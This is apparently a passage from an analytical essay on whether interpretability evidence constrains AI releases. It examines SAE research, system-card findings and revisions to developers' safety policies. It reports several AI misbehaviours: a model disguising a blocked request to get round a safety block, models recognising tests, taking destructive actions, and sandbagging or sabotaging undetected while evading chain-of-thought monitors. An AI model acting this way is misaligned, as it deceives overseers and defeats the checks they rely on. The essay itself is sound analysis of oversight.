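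At least part of the trouble comes from the labels. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), researchers labelled features differently from Neuronpedia, the public library that Ronge and colleagues had used. With the new labels, steering by SAE performed as well as LoRA, a standard comparison method that retrains a model with little compute by adding a small number of weights. Casper had asked for this kind of comparison two years earlier. The researchers concluded that SAEs can "to an extent, live up to the original hype", though they are not a cure-all.

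Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile become more careful about labels. Ronge and colleagues report that in a 2024 follow-up study, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic treated the automatic labels as hypotheses. The study found that a feature related to discrimination may affect what a model writes about discrimination without predictably making the model more or less biased.

### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

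The clearest false claim about interpretability came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies and had a stake in how governments regulated them. The firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a UK House of Lords inquiry argued for open-source AI and against "overbearing regulations".

One passage, which Rushing quoted in his reply to Casper, responded to the objection that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. It told the Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Another commenter traced the same claim to an open letter to President Biden that a16z had published in November 2023. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. According to the commenter, Carmack later said he had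 not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, admitted that the claim was false.

Casper suspected that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the claim, but the claim can't have come from the May 2024 paper, because the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) had already taken its evidence and published its report that February. Anthropic had announced its results on the one-layer model in October 2023, a month before the letter to Biden, and that might have had some influence. But results on a toy model fall far short of showing that no AI model is a black box any more. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, blamed the firm entirely and accused it of "bald faced lies" to governments. We can't tell from the text whether the claim was knowingly false. It counts as safety-washing either way, because the firm told lawmakers that a safety problem had been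 solved when it hadn't.

No interpretability team made this claim, and several researchers, to their credit, objected to it. But their objections appeared mostly on forums and social media, while the claim went to a parliament and a president. One commenter suggested that researchers write with hostile readers in mind, but admitted that this would be a burden and might not be worth it. It probably wouldn't have stopped a16z, because a lobbyist can ignore a paper's findings however they are worded.

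### Results that made a company's own method look worse

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published some of the strongest evidence against SAEs. In an experiment reported in March 2025, the team trained several detectors to recognize harmful requests from a model's internal activity, then tested them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, including jailbreaks. This is close to what a safety monitor has to do, because attackers keep inventing new prompts.

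A linear probe, the simple weighted sum that Anthropic later used in its classifiers, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features learned them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but retraining them closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than one that used the original activity, which suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information.

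The team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Nanda explained that this experiment was only one reason. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, including attempts to make a model forget what it knew about a subject. He wrote that the few successes felt contrived, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it "really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

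Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the failure didn't prove that the features were wrong. He thought that when a simple method does as well as interpretability, researchers should draw the broader conclusion that interpretability is less necessary than they had supposed. In his view, a probe of this kind hardly counts as interpretability.

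In 2024 Marks and his colleagues studied a model that guessed people's professions from their biographies, and used SAE features to stop it from relying on gender. Casper praised the study as a better example than Anthropic's because its tasks were practical and not hand-picked. Deleting certain words from the biographies was later found to work well too, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought. Ronge and colleagues note that he and his co-authors dropped the phrase about tasks that were not cherry-picked when they updated the paper in 2025.

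OpenAI was also frank about its first large SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 in June 2024 with 16 million features. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that replacing GPT-4's internal activity with the SAE's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The SAE had therefore missed much of what made GPT-4 good. The organisers of a public event on the subject, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, nevertheless answered "Really well" to their own question about how well such techniques had scaled to large models.

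Anthropic publishes its less finished work with similar warnings. In July 2024, two months after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, it published a *Circuits Updates* (2024) that included a piece by Olah on the field's next five hurdles. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) repeats the warning, introduces a new kind of SAE and calls SAEs in general "a valuable tool". DeepMind's change of direction did not persuade everyone, and the two companies disagree at least partly in good faith about what the tools are for.

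### From a published result to a gate

In these cases, the technical papers are the most careful documents, even if some of their headline claims are too broad. Publicity tends to focus on the most striking demonstration, and Amodei's count of features shows that a chief executive's essay can give a higher number than the research it describes. The worst exaggeration came from people who had not done the research and wanted to use it in an argument about regulation.

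That is mildly encouraging for supporters of gates, because a competent judge would read the research and ignore the blog posts. But the researchers wrote those careful papers when candour did their employers very little harm. Templeton and colleagues could admit that they had no rigorous way to evaluate their features, and Anthropic could still sell Claude 3 Sonnet. DeepMind's team could report that SAEs did worse than a simple probe and then work on something else. At a gate, either admission would be a reason to refuse permission to scale, and the company's lawyers and executives would want to read the draft before it was published.

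A gate would also change what developers have to prove with the same experiments. Anthropic set out to show that interpretable features exist in a large model, and a few well-chosen examples are good evidence of that. A developer at a gate would have to show that something dangerous is absent from its model, which no number of chosen examples can do. It would have to report how much of the model its tools cover and how often they miss what they are meant to detect.

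Suppose Larch had used an SAE to search its model in March. It could have told its judges that it had found features for deception and power-seeking, that these features influenced the model's behaviour, and that none of them was active during 10,000 test conversations. All of that could be true, but the judges would still need to know how often the deception feature is inactive when a model is known to be lying, and Larch would have an incentive to avoid that question.

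## Has interpretability evidence ever held up a model's release?

No developer appears to have publicly delayed a model because of interpretability findings. Anthropic's system cards are the best place to look for such a case. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic has examined the internals of several new models and published what it found, although its policy didn't require any particular result. It publishes these findings when it is launching a model, so a bad finding could harm the company more than the admissions in its research papers did.

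Anthropic's cards describe some interpretability findings that worried the company, others that reassured it, and others that made no visible difference to what it did. The result for Sonnet 4.5 was both worrying and reassuring.

### How Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it stopped noticing the test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on "white-box" tests, which examine the model's internals. A commenter on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted 26 pages of this work in a 65-page alignment assessment, which made up 44% of the card.

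Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of bad behaviour in alignment tests. To find out why, the researchers compared the model's internals at different points in training and looked for features that had grown stronger. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that some of these features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. They seemed to represent the idea that the situation was artificial.

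The researchers then suppressed those features by steering. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity, and *v* is the pattern that goes with recognising a test, steering replaces *x* with

*x* − α*v*,

where α sets how strongly to suppress the pattern. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Lindsey's figure of about 8% comes from this kind of experiment.

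The concern was that the tests might be unreliable, because a score of 0% means little if the model recognises that it is being tested. But the same experiment also gave reassurance. Transformer reports that even with this recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic released it.

The 8% could be wrong in either direction. Steering removed only part of the recognition, so a model that was fully convinced might have behaved worse. Steering can also disturb unrelated behaviour. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama towards coffee, it produced output about tea.

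The comparison with earlier models is a bigger problem. A more capable model can do more harm at the same rate of misbehaviour, so a developer that only requires each model to behave as well as the last may take on more risk with every release without deciding to. Anthropic released the model at 8%, but it hadn't published a figure at which it would have held the model back, so outsiders can't tell whether it would also have released it at 30%.

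Even so, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's use of interpretability is more than safety-washing. The company could have published a perfect score without investigating it. Instead, it investigated and told customers and competitors that the score was misleading.

### What the Mythos models seemed to know

Anthropic took a closer look at Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Its researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card. The features they found had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To estimate which ones mattered for a particular action, the researchers used gradients. In its simplest form, the calculation is

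influence of a feature ≈ its strength × how fast the output changes as that strength changes.

This is much quicker than switching off each feature in turn, but it is an approximation, because the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of removing the feature.

Earlier versions of the model had occasionally broken rules while working. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes one episode in which a safety system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request to get round it, and was blocked again. During episodes like this, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning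 left that unclear. It said such actions were very rare.

Nobody needed to look inside the model to discover that it had disguised the request. The internal evidence bears on why it did so, which could greatly affect the remedy. Clearer instructions might be enough if a model misread a rule, but they won't help much if it understood the rule and evaded it.

Anthropic's conclusion is still stronger than the evidence for it. Templeton and colleagues had warned that a feature for lying may show only that a model is representing the idea of a lie. Mythos Preview was writing a disguised command, so a concealment feature might have been active simply because the command concealed something. If Anthropic did read too much into its features, the mistake made its own model look worse, so it is unlikely to be safety-washing.

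The internal analysis again cast doubt on the behavioural tests. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned wiki page, reports that Anthropic detected unspoken suspicion of being tested in the model's internal activity in roughly 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. The other 71% may be unreliable too, because a tool that looks for such suspicion can miss some of it.

Anthropic did give its interpretability researchers a role in something like a gate. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of the tools that would let it act on the company's systems. During that time, a team from alignment, interpretability and security examined the model, according to *Section 4a*, another set of notes on the card. The wiki page lists about a dozen quick checks, including attempts to get the model to smuggle out its own weights and a replay of a week of real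 coding requests from staff.

The day-long check had a trigger, a consequence and a judge. But neither account describes a result that would have obliged the team to refuse, and one day leaves little time for the kind of work that took Larch from March to August. Anthropic did then hold back Mythos Preview from general release, but not because of the concealment features. As Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*, the model was too good at finding security flaws in other people's software.

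Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, published in June, has the clearest example of a finding with no visible consequence. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The same card covers Fable 5, which Anthropic went on to sell.

The launch may well have been justified. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models and other developers' models. But it is unclear from the summary what the internal finding contributed to the decision. Anthropic would presumably also have launched Mythos 5 if the researchers had found that it was unaware it was doing anything wrong, and would have reported that more reassuring finding in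 the card.

### When a clean result should reassure anyone

Critics of voluntary interpretability work can say that evidence without a pass mark is only ever able to reassure. Probability theory gives this complaint a more exact form. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden goal, and a 30% chance that a search of the internals will turn up something suspicious. Its estimate before the search has to equal the average of its possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each is:

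10% = 0.3 × (risk after a suspicious result) + 0.7 × (risk after a clean result).

If a suspicious result would raise Larch's estimate from 10% to 24%, a clean one should lower it to 4%. But if Larch would explain away anything suspicious and stay at 10%, the equation implies that a clean result should leave the estimate at 10% too. A developer that would have dismissed a bad result from a test therefore can't be reassured by a good one.

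Anthropic does better on this than the critics suggest, because its interpretability findings changed what it told the public, sometimes to its own disadvantage. The Sonnet 4.5 findings gave readers of the system card less reason to trust Anthropic's alignment tests, and the Mythos Preview findings gave them more reason to worry about that model's rule-breaking.

Anthropic does not show in these cards that interpretability evidence affects its release decisions. It neither reports a case in which the evidence changed a release nor names in advance a result that would have changed one. Interpretability may have had some influence that the cards don't report, for example by helping researchers choose what to fix between early and final versions of Mythos Preview. But behavioural monitoring had already found the episodes, so it would be hard to tell how much the interpretability work added.

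Interpretability researchers are scarce, and Anthropic has spent their time on checking its products, where they often found something embarrassing. It applied similar methods to Claude Opus 4.7. This shows a real commitment to looking for problems, and it would be unfair to say the company does the work for show. But that commitment is much easier to make than a commitment to stop a release because of what the researchers find.

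Anthropic also has a reasonable defence for not naming a pass mark. Nobody knows how much harm an 8% failure rate in artificial tests implies for real use, or how often the tools miss what they are meant to detect. Any number would be partly arbitrary, and a bad one might block a safe model or allow a dangerous one to be released. Not having a limit may even have made the work more candid, because a 5% limit for Sonnet 4.5 would have given somebody a strong reason to question whether α needed to be so large.

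### Why reading a model's reasoning is not interpretability

OpenAI has relied more on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Because this reasoning is in ordinary language, an automated monitor can search huge amounts of it for signs of cheating or sabotage. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have to work out what a pattern of numbers means before they can search for it.

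But the written steps can leave out whatever determined the model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommends the method as a promising addition to other safeguards, while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Several OpenAI researchers were among the co-authors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

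The broader term is monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A model can be monitorable even if we don't understand it. For example, if a model always writes "I will now cheat" before cheating, a monitor can catch it every time without revealing what causes the cheating.

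In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that this kind of evidence had weakened. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, called this "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

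OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. The evasion occurred largely when testers asked for it. OpenAI had seen no sign of the model hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggested that it could evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff.

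The last reason depends on how the flags work. If the monitor that raised them relied partly on the model's written reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because Astra left more out of that reasoning. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so it probably did improve. But a developer can't measure that improvement well with a tool that the new model has made less reliable.

OpenAI concluded that the results showed the importance of "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model’s chain of thought". This is a good argument for interpretability, but OpenAI made it on the same day it launched the model. As with Mythos 5, the developer reported an unwelcome finding and released the model anyway, though OpenAI also added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools.

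Part of the worry was about Astra's architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra used a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes the next word. Several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

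OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing down any steps, since a model that can plan a sabotage silently has no need to mention it. The other is shaping the written steps on request. Some changes in architecture improved the silent reasoning, and so did lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

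perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results, could make models better at controlling what they write. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

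### The internal signal that can stop a training run

OpenAI does use its models' internals, for monitoring that can halt work within about an hour. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the new system. It starts with activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

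If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the staff responsible. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

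This has a firmer consequence than any interpretability finding in Anthropic's cards but, like the probe in Anthropic's jailbreak defences, it requires very little understanding of the model. Developers seem most willing to stop because of internal evidence when it signals a problem without explaining it. That may be sensible, since such a signal is easy to test and act on, but Hubinger wanted a gate to establish that developers understand their models.

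OpenAI has held back models mostly because of their behaviour. In July 2026 it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It used the failures to build new tests and restored limited access. It later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in behavioural tests.

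### What OpenAI's safety cases would require

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something closer to a gate, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

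The procedure is fairly demanding. Someone who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI was already implementing these rules internally. Everyone with a veto works for the company, but an individual veto is harder to overcome than a majority vote.

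The evidence standard is less complete. It covers how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model, but does not require the developer to explain the model's behaviour from its internals. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external release. Under the guidelines, developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what the grader scores highly.

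One item could make a run depend on interpretability evidence. OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that would block the run. Under such thresholds, the test recognition Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5 could stop a run. Whether this worked would depend on how developers measured recognition. A developer that counts only written remarks such as "this looks like a test" would pass a model that recognises tests silently. To count the silent cases, it would have to examine the model's internals, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

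In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out. He doubted it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about the habit of listing known dangers and addressing them one by one. A model that fails in an unlisted way would pass such a review.

OpenAI published two more statements in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during this process but gives no minimum score. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards each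 time a model was about to cross a set level of capability, measured by perplexity and other tests. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability.

The trigger for OpenAI's standard would depend partly on low perplexity, which Pachocki and colleagues link to better silent reasoning, so models that reached it would tend to be those whose written reasoning revealed least. Developers would need another way to monitor these models, and Pachocki and colleagues name actions and internal activity as alternatives. A strict version of the standard could therefore create the demand for interpretability that Hubinger hoped for, without mentioning interpretability. The current standard has no pass mark, and OpenAI leaves open who would enforce it.

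Google DeepMind offers less evidence for comparison. Its interpretability team's best-known work on one of the company's products is a study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script. The team did not present this research as a condition for releasing the model.

### What safety-washing would look like in a system card

The simplest form of safety-washing would have been to publish Sonnet 4.5's 0% and leave out the steering experiment. A subtler form would be to write that "interpretability analyses found no evidence of hidden goals" based on a tool that nobody had tested on models known to have them. A developer could also report only the comparisons that favour its model, or describe a quick look at a few features as an audit.

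None of the findings described here clearly fits. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported unfavourable results prominently, and Anthropic mentioned that Mythos 5 had behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The closest they come to overstatement is how confident some verdicts sound. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests. It adds that monitoring the model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that many of the evaluators were themselves Claude models, which might share the same blind spots. The critic still calls the card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

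Anthropic (2026) also had to clarify its risk report on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it in April. The new wording made clear that testers had attacked one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the full system. Readers of the first version could have thought the safeguards had passed a harder test than they had. But Anthropic listed the change at the front of the report, which a company trying to mislead people probably wouldn't have done.

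In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model in February 2026, but thought the company's way of assessing models was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably by Opus 5. This problem is not safety-washing, because an honest company could have it too.

Checking the published claims against the published evidence is also limited because the developer chose both. If Anthropic had run five internal analyses on a model and reported only the three that worked, every sentence in its card could be accurate and the card could still be misleading. An outsider could find out only by seeing a list of the analyses Anthropic planned before it knew the results.

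## What did companies do when models approached their safety thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published capability levels that would require them to take burdensome measures, and their models have since reached or come close to several of these levels. Neither company appears to have named an interpretability result that would stop a release, so their responses to the capability levels are the closest evidence we have of how they would behave if a finished model had to pass an interpretability gate.

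### How interpretability dropped out of Anthropic's requirements

Anthropic's first RSP contained a rough sketch of an interpretability gate. Under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", Anthropic guessed at what it would need before it could handle a model that could, for example, copy itself and indefinitely avoid being shut down. One requirement was enough progress in "the science of interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to make an affirmative, evidence-backed case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted external audits, which could have assessed that case, and it had promised to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready.

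Six weeks later, Amodei sounded more definite about the interpretability part. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said ASL-4 would likely require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model". One reader welcomed the sentence and asked what would meet that requirement.

Anthropic had warned that its guesses would probably look little like the final version, and it was right. The table traces the affirmative case through Anthropic's policies of October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026.

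| Version | What the developer has to argue | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | That models won't undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe, using progress in interpretability and two other fields | ASL-4 | A guess |
| 2.0 (2024) | A "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals | When a model can replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development | Expected to become a requirement |
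| 2.2 (2025) | An affirmative case that identifies the main risks from misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels | When a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A requirement |
| 3.0 (2026) | A "strong argument" that models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe | When a model can dramatically speed up AI development | A recommendation to the whole industry |

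Between 2023 and 2025 the requirement became firmer and interpretability disappeared from it. Anthropic could have made the 2025 case using tests of what a model can do, "evidence on AI alignment", and safeguards such as monitoring, without looking inside the model. One respectable reason for this wording is that it doesn't tie the standard to one research method, which Hubinger had also wanted to avoid. In October 2024 Anthropic's models were a long way from replacing a researcher, so the company gained little by loosening the wording. I would count this as an honest revision, as far as an outsider can tell.

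Most of the other changes in the 2024 version also look honest. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had originally chosen was dangerous enough. That is a claim about risk, which anyone can dispute on its merits. Anthropic also publicly admitted, in its record of policy changes, that it had broken some of its own rules, which a company trying to look better than it was would probably not have done. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

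### Two weeks in February

The timing of version 3.0 is more awkward. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming difficult to rule out. The policy then in force required Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. Anthropic abolished the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0.

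Anthropic replaced it with a single, higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously used this description for its upper threshold for automated research, and that the company no longer commits to producing the affirmative case. The requirement, which might have applied to the next model, became a recommendation to the industry about a later model.

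Anthropic denied that a model had reached the trigger and then rewrote the rule, which looks like two of the four forms of safety-washing in quick succession. The charge of denial is fairly weak, though, because Anthropic had little to gain from a false verdict. Crossing the lower threshold would not have forced a pause, only required the affirmative case and ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which covered some of the same ground as the affirmative case.

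The charge of rewriting is stronger, because Anthropic did remove a promise just as it was about to matter. Version 3.0 partly makes up for this by adding a category for sabotage by AI systems with broad access to sensitive work. Anthropic expects to be able to argue convincingly that its models will not cause a catastrophe through such sabotage, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

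Anthropic kept adjusting its thresholds after February. In April it specified that the new research threshold referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without AI progressing twice as fast. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", and in July it narrowed the research threshold again. Anthropic also strengthened oversight slightly. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

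Each of these changes may be an improvement. But when a developer revises its threshold every few months, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model stayed below the threshold or the developer changed it.

### What changed before Opus 4 came out

Anthropic has only once had a model reach one of its higher thresholds, in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The safeguards against misuse were a considerable success, but the security standard turned out less well.

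The 2024 version covered theft by Anthropic's own employees, with one exception in a footnote for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them, and called the change a "minor revision".

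This is the clearest case of a company lowering its standard to fit a finished product. Karnofsky thought that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, but Anthropic did not claim that they had become less dangerous. In its favour, Anthropic published the change, and the old wording was ambiguous enough that employees had disagreed about what it meant. But a security expert who read only the announcement that Opus 4 met the ASL-3 standard would not have known that Anthropic had relaxed the standard the week before.

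A promise about ASL-4 came due in the same month. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any model beyond the point that triggered ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned the commitment. Anthropic had described some capabilities that would require ASL-4, including substantial help for a state's weapons programme, and its policy called for a check that Opus 4 had not reached them. But it said only that it planned to add more information later about the ASL-4 safeguards.

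Whether Anthropic kept its word therefore depends on what it had promised to define. The 2023 text supports both readings, because it refers to evaluations in one place and to ASL-4 as a whole in another. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed its changes to the commitment in a marked-up copy of the policy, though not explicitly on the web page that linked to it.

It also left Anthropic with a trigger for ASL-4 but no standard that anyone could hold the company to when a model reached that trigger, as Hubinger's critics had feared in 2023.

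### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

When it published the rewrite, Anthropic gave three main reasons, which it said combined to create a structural problem.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that saying "we can't rule it out" persuaded hardly anyone.

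Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected. It wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions had yet to make much progress at the federal level in the United States. Finally, it thought a company acting alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards Anthropic had planned for higher levels.

Anthropic's claim that it deliberately chose not to make ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet is fairly credible. ASL-4 had no settled content, so the company could have defined it as whatever it already did and announced that it had complied. Outsiders would have struggled to prove that anything had been lost. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the rule in public, knowing that people would be angry.

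Anthropic's openness about its reasons doesn't make them good. Only the first is about how dangerous the models are, and even there Anthropic said that it didn't know. The others are about what the company could manage and what its rivals would do. Judged by whether a developer cites lower risk or greater difficulty, version 3.0 was mostly an admission that the old rule had begun to constrain Anthropic.

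Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has built, or is about to build, a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will hold back development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It drops this requirement once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make strong safety arguments that Anthropic can't yet match.

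Mowshowitz's unkind summary of the promise, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic commits to safety only if it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". He agreed with *TIME* magazine that the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge. His summary leaves out some unconditional commitments, such as keeping ASL-3 protections in place, but it describes the promise to delay fairly. Neither condition for delay is likely to hold in a close race, when a company is most tempted to compromise on safety.

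### "An enormous amount of pressure"

Karnofsky's account of the period before the rewrite is the best evidence of how thresholds affect the people who apply them. Anthropic's leaders knew that the old policy would require a slowdown or a pause if they declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds. A slowdown or pause could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

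He had reason to emphasise the pressure, since it was one of his arguments for the rewrite, which he had been pushing for about a year. He also has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. But few executives volunteer that their employer's safety judgements were under strain, and the admission gives outsiders a reason to doubt every favourable verdict from that time. His assurance that the verdicts were reasonable is worth less, because people under pressure are usually poor judges of whether it affected them.

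A calculation with invented figures shows how the pressure can work on somebody honest. Suppose a company expects to lose $30bn if it treats a model as safe when the model has really crossed a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that it has crossed. If the company cares only about its own losses, it should declare the threshold crossed whenever

*p* × $30bn > cost of declaring.

If the safeguards are ready and declaring costs $0.5bn, a company should declare when *p* is above about 2%. If declaring means a two-year halt at $0.5bn a month, the cost is $12bn, and the company should declare only when *p* is above 40%. A company that put *p* at 20% in both cases would announce the first threshold and deny the second, though the evidence for each was equally strong.

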